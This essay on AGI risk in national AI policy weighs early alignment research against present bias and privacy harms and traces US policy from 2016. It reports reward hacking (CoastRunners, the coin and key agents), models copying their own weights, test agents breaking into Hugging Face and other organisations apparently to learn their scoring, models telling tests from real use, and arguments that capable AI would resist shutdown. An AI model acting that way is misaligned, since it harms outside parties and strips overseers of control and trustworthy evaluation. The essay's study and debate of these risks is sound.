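# AGI risk in national AI policy: the case for aligning AI with human values in advance, and how it is weighed against bias and privacy harms

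## What it means to align AI with human values before AGI exists

Governments making policy on artificial intelligence (AI) have to divide limited money, staff and legislative time between present problems and possible future ones. Banks, employers and police forces already use AI to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and where officers patrol, and some of these systems treat people unfairly or expose private information. Some researchers expect future AI to match people at most mental work. They want governments to fund research and write rules for it now, because they think nobody may be able to correct such a system once it is running. Critics answer that governments should first deal with the harms from existing systems. People on both sides say they want AI "aligned with human values", but they often mean different things by it.

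### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), part of a series of scientific assessments that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Britain, raises the threshold to all or almost all such tasks. An AGI could draft a tax appeal, plan a bridge repair and run a chemistry project, each about as well as a trained person. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. A government that wants alignment work finished "before AGI" has a later deadline if AGI means almost all tasks than if it means most. Official documents often use the term without defining it.

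Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It would, for example, outdo leading physicists at physics and leading generals at military planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with a 2014 book. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that some writers treat it as a synonym for AGI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value rather than some other goal. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a failure in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which programmers trained an AI agent to maximise its score. The agent went round in circles, hitting obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race, because the programmers had rewarded a stand-in for what they wanted. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay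 in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old place, which showed that it had learned the wrong rule even though the reward was correct.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto rented servers and keep working after its operator has ordered a shutdown. In at least one laboratory study, according to Bengio and colleagues, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. For the severe scenarios, a system must also be able to evade countermeasures, tend to use that ability against people, and operate in a setting that gives it the access to do so. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire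 the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

Official and scholarly definitions of loss of control also differ in what they cover. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds systems that recursively self-improve, meaning that they repeatedly raise their own abilities. A model that its developer can still switch off but can no longer reliably correct would meet the EU's definition but not that of Bengio and colleagues.

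Near-term harms are harms that AI systems already cause. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite racially biased recommendations from parole and predictive policing systems, which developers had trained on historically compromised data. A hospital AI system that exposed patients' records would be an example of a privacy harm.

### Doing what the operator wants, and doing what is right

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that an intent-aligned AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". The broader concept of value alignment requires a system to act in keeping with human values, which raises the question of whose values. In a benefits office, for example, a system could be aligned in one sense but not the other.

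Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 applications for housing benefit, 10,000 of them from an ethnic minority. In each group, 2 per cent of applicants cheat. In past years inspectors checked 5 per cent of majority applicants and 20 per cent of minority applicants because of where they made their rounds. They caught 90 cheats in the majority and 40 in the minority. The recorded fraud rate is therefore 0.1 per cent for the majority and 0.4 per cent for the minority, and this fourfold gap comes entirely from the difference in inspection rates.

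The ministry now orders a system that ranks new applications by their resemblance to proven fraud. The developers leave ethnicity out of the data, but postcode and type of work carry much of the same information. Minority applicants are overrepresented at the top of the list, and honest families among them wait months for their money while inspectors check their documents. The system is intent aligned because it does exactly what the ministry asked, but it is not value aligned in any society that counts equal treatment among its values.

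A defender of intent alignment could object that the ministry wanted to find fraud, not repeat the pattern of old inspections, and so never got what it intended. Sometimes that will be true, and telling the ministry will be enough to get the system changed. But the ministry may not care, or may think the savings justify the delays, and then a system that does what the ministry wants will keep harming people who had no say in the order. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that Christiano's notion of intent alignment requires a system to act on something like a hypothesis about what the person wants. A ranking program has no such hypothesis, so it only behaves as an intent-aligned system would. A far more capable AI could have one and still carry out the ministry's unfair order.

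Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the ground more finely, into six things with which an AI system might align. The benefits office helps to tell them apart:

- *Instructions*: the system ranks applications by resemblance to past fraud, with complete literalness.
- *Expressed intentions*: it grasps what the officials meant, including what they left unsaid, such as that it should not bury the inspectors in trivial cases.
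- *Revealed preferences*: it infers the office's goals from what the staff do. Since the inspectors kept returning to minority districts, it would learn to do the same. Gabriel warns that data of this kind can reflect entrenched discrimination.
- *Informed preferences*: it does what the officials would want if they were rational and knew all the facts. They would then know about the skewed records, but as Gabriel notes, following David Hume, full information and sound reasoning are compatible with bad ends.
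- *Interests*: it does what is objectively best for people. That still leaves open how to trade the taxpayer's interest against the applicant's.
- *Values*: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

Gabriel favours the last, moral principles, partly because they can combine the others. For example, a system might follow its operator's directions within limits that protect everybody else. Because people hold different reasonable moral views, he thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, rather than to look for the one true moral theory and build it in. He leaves open who has the right to choose.

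Much technical research postpones that question. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes that the field mostly tries to align AI with its operator's intent, in the hope of averting the worst catastrophes, and objects that blind obedience to an operator can harm third parties. Intent still matters, because a system that ignores its operators is no use for fairness either, and Gabriel and Ghazavi accept that aligning AI with intentions may be a stepping stone. For a government the difficulty is political as well as technical, because perfect intent alignment would give more power to whoever gives the orders, which is sometimes the government itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports a compromise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which society sets broad bounds and users choose within them, though somebody still has to decide what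 those bounds are.

### Why the same phrase serves both sides

Gabriel and Ghazavi treat biased algorithms and the safety of highly advanced AI as parts of one problem. Their present-day examples include language systems that tied occupations to gender stereotypes, and facial-analysis and healthcare tools that worked less well for women and non-white people. They call this "social value misalignment", meaning that the technology departs from what society wants of it, including fairness. They add that such systems can compound disadvantage by hiding its source, which makes the disadvantage harder to contest.

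Bostrom argues that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a more intelligent machine will not necessarily be kinder. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also predict that almost any goal would give a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources, even at people's expense. Russell proposes leaving the system uncertain about its true objective, so that it defers to people and lets them turn it off. Supervision is also difficult because people would have to judge work they could not fully follow. Researchers have proposed breaking these judgements into smaller ones, or having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

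At both ends, the system optimises a stand-in that differs from what people care about. In CoastRunners the stand-in was the score, and in the benefits office it was the record of past convictions. Gabriel and Ghazavi also find a gap in the technical work, which tends to focus on one person directing one machine. A benefits system affects thousands of people who never gave it an instruction, and an AGI might affect everybody. Gabriel and Ghazavi want principles that the people affected could widely endorse, and they caution that research on advanced systems should not overshadow the question of which values to build in.

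This is a philosophical case for a shared concept, and it seems a good one. It does not establish that the same money buys both things. An audit of the benefits system would tell a government very little about whether an AGI would accept being switched off, and research on off-switches would do nothing for the families waiting for their rent. (Some researchers reject the division into near-term and long-term problems altogether.)

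Policy documents use the phrase broadly. The World Economic Forum's white paper *AI Value Alignment* (2024) illustrates the idea with patient privacy in hospitals and fair credit scoring. Its introduction also says humans must stay responsible even as AI systems become more intelligent than people "and control becomes an issue". Officials worried about either discrimination or superintelligence could endorse it. A government's promise to align AI with human values is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which research it funds and which conduct it requires.

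### How the concern reached governments

People worried about giving machines the wrong purpose before the field had a name. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), for an essay on the coming machine age. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that his drafts of the essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), drew on old stories about genies and on "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father gets his wish through the death of his son. The newspaper did not run the essay at the time, and a scholar found it in an archive in 2012, so Wiener's early public warning came through his books. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he advised leaving a djinnee in its bottle, and by 1960 he was writing that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into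 the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One contemporary replied that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that nobody put in, but Wiener's fear was that people would put in the wrong thing. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good raised related fears. In 2014 Russell called for autonomous systems to align their values with those of the humans around them, a statement quoted in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024). The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference, asked the same of highly autonomous systems. Canada published the first national AI strategy that year, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 30 other countries and regions that had done so by December 2020, though having a strategy does not mean that a government had taken up Wiener's question.

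### What a government can do, and whom it binds

A national AI strategy sets goals and describes how to meet them. It is usually not law. It doesn't require companies to do anything, and a later government can drop it.

Research funding binds only its recipients, and only to the terms of the grant, but it can still shape a field, particularly where companies have little commercial reason to do the work. Funders can draw on existing research agendas such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts on its website. The agenda lists assessing loss-of-control risk alongside assessing an AI system's effects on society.

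Testing institutes supply evidence about AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has built tools for testing AI agents in closed environments, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has developed tests of whether outsiders can hijack an agent. Institutes can publish worrying results, but they can compel a developer to hand over a model, or keep one off the market, only if a law gives them that power.

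Binding law carries penalties. Much of the law on near-term harms predates today's AI. The World Economic Forum's hospital example, for instance, rests on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, an American statute that protects patients' data whether or not software is involved. There is less law on loss of control, and it is newer. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most capable models to address such risks. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, would have no legal force unless Congress enacted it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* doubts that legislators can keep pace with increasingly powerful models, and so argues for building values into the systems themselves. The paper may be right about speed, but its approach leaves developers to decide which values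 to build in unless they are bound by a law or public process.

Voluntary agreements depend on signatories' good faith and concern for their reputations. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues class the Code as non-binding, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which is law. A company that declines to sign must still meet the Act's duties. Companies that chose to sign, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

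Even a binding text may do less about AGI than its preamble suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* distinguishes provisions that address a risk specific to general-purpose AI from those that only cite such AI as a motive. For example, a statute might open with a warning about machines beyond human control, which would have no legal effect, and then require only that companies label synthetic images.

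## The argument for acting before AGI arrives, and the objections to it

The case for governments acting early on AGI is mainly about timing. If something goes wrong with AGI, it may by then be too late to start work on a remedy. People can accept this argument without thinking that disaster is likely. Bostrom, Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, have each stated parts of the case, which together make five premises and a conclusion.

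1. A very capable AI system may pursue a goal that nobody intended, and may gather resources and resist shutdown in order to reach it. Bostrom set out the reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Russell illustrated it in *Human Compatible* (2019).
2. Once such a system is running, people may be unable to correct it or switch it off. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, expects that a superintelligence with a goal of preserving itself would make shutdown difficult, for instance by copying itself across the internet.
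3. Nobody has a highly reliable way to build AI that is certain to be safe, and finding one takes time. Bengio calls for large investments now, so that solutions exist before companies reach AGI.
4. Clear warning may come too late. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and Bengio reports that some experts expect superintelligence to follow within a few months or years.
5. Law moves more slowly than AI. Bengio thinks the necessary institutions and treaties could take years to negotiate and put into effect.

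Therefore governments should fund the research and prepare the rules before AGI exists.

The argument for acting before AGI arrives depends largely on the claim that people may be unable to correct a bad system. If they could always correct it, a government could wait for harm and then repair it, as governments do with most products.

A more general version of the timing problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is older than the debate about AGI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet tell what it will do. By the time they can see its effects, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss social media, which is a good example, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's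 *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity. Many people blamed recommendation algorithms for social ills, but regulators were slow to act, and researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms did.

The dilemma is a problem for both sides, because waiting makes a technology harder to change, while early rules may aim at the wrong thing. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people could later reverse, since forecasts were so poor. The argument about AGI goes further than he did, because it concerns a technology that might become impossible to correct, whereas he worried mostly about the expense of making changes.

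### Would a capable system pursue a goal nobody intended?

The first premise rests on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" (greater intelligence does not bring better goals) and "instrumental convergence thesis" (almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and stay switched on). In Russell's best-known example, which combines the two, somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

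The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that intelligent agents will therefore pursue it. He especially denies that they will pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control, which the argument for existential risk requires. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI system might likewise have a use for power but not take it if doing so conflicted with its other values.

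Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Thorstad works through a small example in which the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room leads to further states, but shutting down does not. If the same rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, entering a room is the best move in at least as many of the assignments as shutting down is, because the rooms give the agent more chances to reach a high reward. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them. They also conjecture that these agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

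Thorstad answers that counting the ways values could be shuffled among states does not show how a particular system will behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. It would have gone into one of the rooms if a state there had been assigned the 3 instead, but this matters only if training could easily have produced those other values, and the model does not cover training. Thorstad also describes a variant in which the single shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most rewards now favour entering Dreamland, so either engineers have an easy fix for power-seeking or the counting is a poor guide to behaviour.

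This seems right as a criticism of the proof. It gives less reason to dismiss the risk, because a government may reasonably insure against a danger that nobody has proved. Thorstad's reasons for optimism are also weaker than his criticisms. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task when only the result earns a reward.

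Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found mixed evidence from the behaviour of real systems. There were many failures like the CoastRunners one, some of them in systems already in use. A healthcare screening system from 2019, for instance, used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients had unequal access to care, less money was spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Hadshar also cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than weaker ones did, sometimes very suddenly. But she knew of no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power, and she called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". She interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptical about existential risk.

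Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues against the orthogonality thesis. He starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible events matter to a decision. An agent that judged every action solely by its effect on one final goal would have more possibilities to examine than any computer could handle, and its endless list of potential obstacles would have to include termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10 to the power of 2,000 forms. Language models avoid this explosion because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model that plans a paperclip factory will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing people have written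 points to that choice.

Heylighen's argument works well against a machine that calculates everything from scratch. But a system does not need a complete list of obstacles to identify one person with access to the off switch, and humans seek power using rules of thumb. Bengio also points out that developers now turn text-predicting models into agents through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, and that such agents have immense commercial and military value. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Heylighen himself warns that heavy pressure to maximise one measure encourages a system to exploit loopholes. His reassurance therefore applies better to a model trained mainly on human text than to an agent trained hard for results.

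### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the test environment was supposed to keep them isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests that it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two more incidents that came to light later, one in May involving RubyGems, a software repository, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

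The events at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer's own agents can access outside systems without authorization. In the Hugging Face case, if METR is right about the purpose, the agents did so for something as narrow as a test score. The models behind the attack could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, so GPT-4o's refusal seems less reassuring. These events are evidence that capable systems may do harmful things nobody intended.

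The attack is much weaker evidence about AGI. The agents were taking tests of hacking skill, so they were already looking for ways into computers, and nobody has shown that they sought lasting power or could have resisted a determined effort to stop them. OpenAI contained its agents but was slow to recognise them. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. By OpenAI's own account, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

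### Could people correct it afterwards?

Bengio's doubt that people could always regain control is based on instrumental convergence. A system might protect itself because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal, and it could use persuasion, threats or cyberattacks to keep people from turning it off. The more capable the system, the less certain it is that its operators could shut it down.

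Narayanan and Kapoor think this picture ignores how organisations adopt technology. A company or ministry lets a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory. As a real example, they cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo now leads the industry, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. They also want most protection placed outside the AI model, in secure power grids and financial controls, where it works against both human and AI attackers.

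Gradual trust works only if a system shows its faults early, because one that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this sort of deception as an engineering problem, and they note that developers have the advantage of being able to examine a system from the inside. But Thorstad accepts that even current systems are difficult to interpret, which limits this advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, disputes that control is enough without alignment.

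The comparison with cars is also only partly helpful. When a car hits somebody, people know at once which company to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies did not face this pressure because their harms were hard to trace, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media. The Hugging Face attack raises a further difficulty because it harmed an outsider during the test, before any customer had entrusted those agents with anything.

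None of this shows that control would fail. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require, though they were improving in relevant ways. Supporters of early action can accept that judgement because their claim is about later systems.

### Does early research study the right systems?

Bengio does not estimate how long alignment research will take, and it is hard to see how anyone could while researchers disagree about what a solution would look like. The record so far is not encouraging. OpenAI's boat-racing agent dates from 2016, and ten years later the company's far more capable agents were attacking another firm, apparently to learn about a score.

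Researchers who start early may also study the wrong kind of system. When Bostrom published his book in 2014, many people pictured advanced AI as a program with a goal written into it. Thorstad agrees that such goals are easy to get badly wrong, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would need its goals in such a crude form, given how well language models already understand instructions. He also notes that many demonstrations of misdirected learning rely on very simple systems. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. AGI may differ from today's language models as much as those models differ from the chest-opening agent, in which case much of today's research will be of little use.

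At least one early idea carried over to later systems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which behaviour they preferred. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect alignment to do little against deliberate misuse, but they credit it with reducing harmful and biased output and helping to make language models commercially usable.

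A funder cannot tell from that one success which of today's projects will last. A cautious funder might favour work whose value depends less on the design of future systems, such as ways of detecting deception or reporting accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor would also spend more on questions that capability tests cannot answer. For example, researchers know little about how criminals use AI in practice.

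### When AGI might come, and how much warning there will be

Sceptics about AGI often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Academics made up 67 per cent of the respondents and company staff 19 per cent, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers, who saw fundamental weaknesses in the AI of the time. These included poor long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

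The question was about a method and gave no date, so someone who expected a new approach to produce AGI within ten years could still have answered "very unlikely". The respondents were also concerned about risk, with 77 per cent prioritising systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI.

AI systems have changed considerably since then, particularly in how long they can work without help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by February 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR uses a more generous standard, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measured about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, which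 is the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. Open-ended research has proved harder. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), cited by Heylighen, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

So the survey's description of what AI can do is out of date. It is less clear whether the majority was wrong, because many recent gains came from techniques developers added after initial training, and people can argue about whether that counts as scaling up current approaches.

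Current AI forecasts seem to be decades apart. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures Project, April 2026) gives mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the forecaster, for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert on the institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

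The two groups are forecasting different things. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which would include judges, therapists and diplomats as well as programmers. Both groups could be right if an automated coder arrived in 2029 and AGI in 2050. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80 per cent, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is very roughly 40 per cent. The two groups probably do disagree about how long after an automated coder AGI would arrive. The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits, and Bengio also thinks that AI able to do AI research could greatly shorten the path to superhuman systems.

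Some invented figures show why a late date does not by itself justify waiting. Suppose alignment research needs eight years, and clear warning comes three years before AGI. A government that starts when the warning comes will have its answer five years after AGI arrives:

| AGI arrives | Clear warning | Research finished, if it starts at the warning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2032 | 2040 | 5 years |
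| 2050 | 2047 | 2055 | 5 years |

A later arrival of AGI gives governments more time to prepare only if they start before the warning. Those that wait for the warning will be short of time by the same amount whenever AGI arrives. If preparation took eight years, a government that knew AGI would arrive in 2050 could safely wait until 2042, but no forecaster can predict the date that precisely.

This result depends entirely on the eight years of research and the three years of warning, and nobody knows either figure. With ten years' warning, waiting would do no harm. AI tools might also shorten the research. And if early researchers can study only the wrong systems, starting early achieves less than it seems to. Suppose they can do two of the eight years' work in advance, but the other six have to wait for the systems whose behaviour gives the warning. The early start then saves two years,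 which may be well worth having, but the research still finishes three years after AGI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves rapidly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, in January 2025, described the same dilemma, and the February 2026 edition does not recommend a policy. It treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration in AI development as plausible paths to 2030.

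The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and his co-writers intend it to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. A minister who read only this report would therefore get a good account of the dilemma for future risks but little help in weighing them against present ones.

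Warning also depends on people reporting what they see, because a near miss that stays inside a company gives a government no extra time to act. LawAI worries that incidents like those of 2026 will go unreported unless regulators interpret the reporting rules according to their purpose.

### Is law too slow, or early law too clumsy?

Bengio thinks a treaty on AGI would need a way to check that countries complied. Governments were able to agree to limit nuclear weapons because inspectors could verify compliance, but no reliable equivalent exists for AI. Bengio suggests building controls into the specialised chips that AI requires. These controls would take time to develop and install, so he wants the work to start well before there is a treaty to enforce.

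Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulation is too slow, which they call the "pacing problem", but they dispute the remedy. Early laws can lock in categories that make little sense later. For example, a law might treat insurance as a high-risk use of AI, although this would cover both a program that rejects claims and one that merely reads scanned forms. Precautions against superintelligence may also worsen other dangers. Confining powerful models to a few licensed companies would help a government monitor the models, but it would concentrate power, and a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it.

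Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, meaning that society should become better at absorbing harm from any source. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, uses computer security as an example. When computer viruses and worms spread, companies improved their software and paid people who found faults in it, and governments did not restrict access to the internet. The US government did try to restrict encryption, which criminals could use, but it later had to give way, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when a government restricts an activity because of harms that have not yet happened, when the burden falls on people who did not cause them, or when officials bypass the normal process of making law.

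These are good reasons to be careful with bans and licences. But resilience takes preparation too, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has been bad at the ordinary policymaking it requires. Their examples also come from dangers that society survived and could learn from, such as computer viruses, which did a great deal of damage before security improved. If a failure of AGI could be permanent, people might not get a second attempt, so the dispute again depends on whether they could correct such a system.

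*Radical Optionality* argues for a middle course, in which the government builds up its ability to respond without choosing the eventual rules in advance. Its premises are that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the change will take or how best to govern it. Hiring technical staff and setting up channels for reporting accidents would fit this approach. It is close to what Collingridge recommended, and Narayanan and Kapoor support similar measures, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. It would not satisfy somebody who thinks that AGI is two years away and that only a binding limit could help.

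### How much should a government pay?

Even a government that accepts all five premises has to decide how much to spend. One common method is to multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability. Suppose a government is considering a £100m research programme and believes there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI disaster costing £10tn, an expected loss of £500bn. If the programme reduces that chance by 0.1 per cent of its value, from 5 per cent to 4.995 per cent, the expected benefit is £500m, five times the cost. If it reduces the chance by only 0.01 per cent of its value, the expected benefit is £50m, half the cost. The programme breaks even at a reduction of 0.02 per cent.

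The least certain number in the calculation is the effect that alignment research would have on the risk of an AGI disaster. A finance ministry could not determine by experiment whether the right figure is 0.1 or 0.01, because nobody has yet done the research and the disaster has never happened. The decision depends on this number, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could agree about everything else and still reach opposite conclusions.

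The 5 per cent figure is also uncertain. Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 people who had published machine-learning papers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures are personal judgements, which often vary by orders of magnitude. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player knows what is in the deck, but there is no similar basis for estimating the risk of an AI disaster. They compare this risk to that of an asteroid which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That estimate reflected ignorance about the asteroid's path, which further observation resolved. They think research could similarly show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real possibility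 for the kinds of systems people are building.

This argument against relying on the calculation also supports some of the spending. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI risks, partly to reduce the uncertainty, although they would choose different projects from Bengio's. Critics who call AGI a distraction would rather spend the £100m on people whom AI systems already harm. On the same evidence, restrictions are harder to justify than research. A licensing scheme would limit what companies and individuals may do, and people would lose the benefits of any AI it kept off the market, which nobody can reliably estimate.

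## United States: from a research aim in 2016 to the "Super Intelligence" policy of 2026

In October 2016 the Obama White House published two documents about the future of AI. One advised officials not to let worries about AGI shape current policy. The other listed long-term safety and value alignment among the subjects the government wanted researchers to study. Administrations of both parties have mostly kept to that division since, encouraging alignment research but asking little of the companies that build the most powerful models. Policy on bias, however, has changed sharply when the presidency changed hands.

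### Two documents of October 2016

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, defined general AI as a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council agreed with what it described as the consensus among industry experts that nobody would build such a system for at least decades. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

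The council's main reason was that the right policies hardly depended on whether the fears were justified. Either way, the government should address the risks it could already see, such as risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund research on more capable systems and how to manage them. The council added that fairness and safety were related engineering problems, because in both, engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and collect evidence that a system will not fail. Gabriel and Ghazavi made a similar argument five years later.

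The companion document, the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, had seven strategies, one of them on safety and security. It included a short passage on long-term safety and value alignment. The passage considered systems that might eventually rewrite their own software, which the plan called recursive self-improvement, and proposed four lines of research:

- systems that monitor themselves and check that their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals;
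- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend;
- ways of representing values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

Confinement looks the most practical of these today, given the Hugging Face attack.

The two documents agree more than their tone suggests. The council wanted some longer-term research, and the plan did not propose regulation. But the plan only set objectives and left each agency to decide what to fund, so alignment became a stated government aim but had no budget of its own.

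Many speakers at the public workshops that preceded the documents also put short-term concerns ahead of AGI, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that there would be ample time to deal with AGI later. Six days before the council's report came out, Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people concerned about near-term threats and those concerned about long-term threats had more in common than they supposed, because some actions would address both.

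The council's claim that the same policies suited both cases was reasonable in 2016, when there were no models like today's to regulate. Secure software, better testing and officials who understand AI are useful whatever one thinks of AGI. The claim is weaker for narrower measures, such as an audit of the benefits office.

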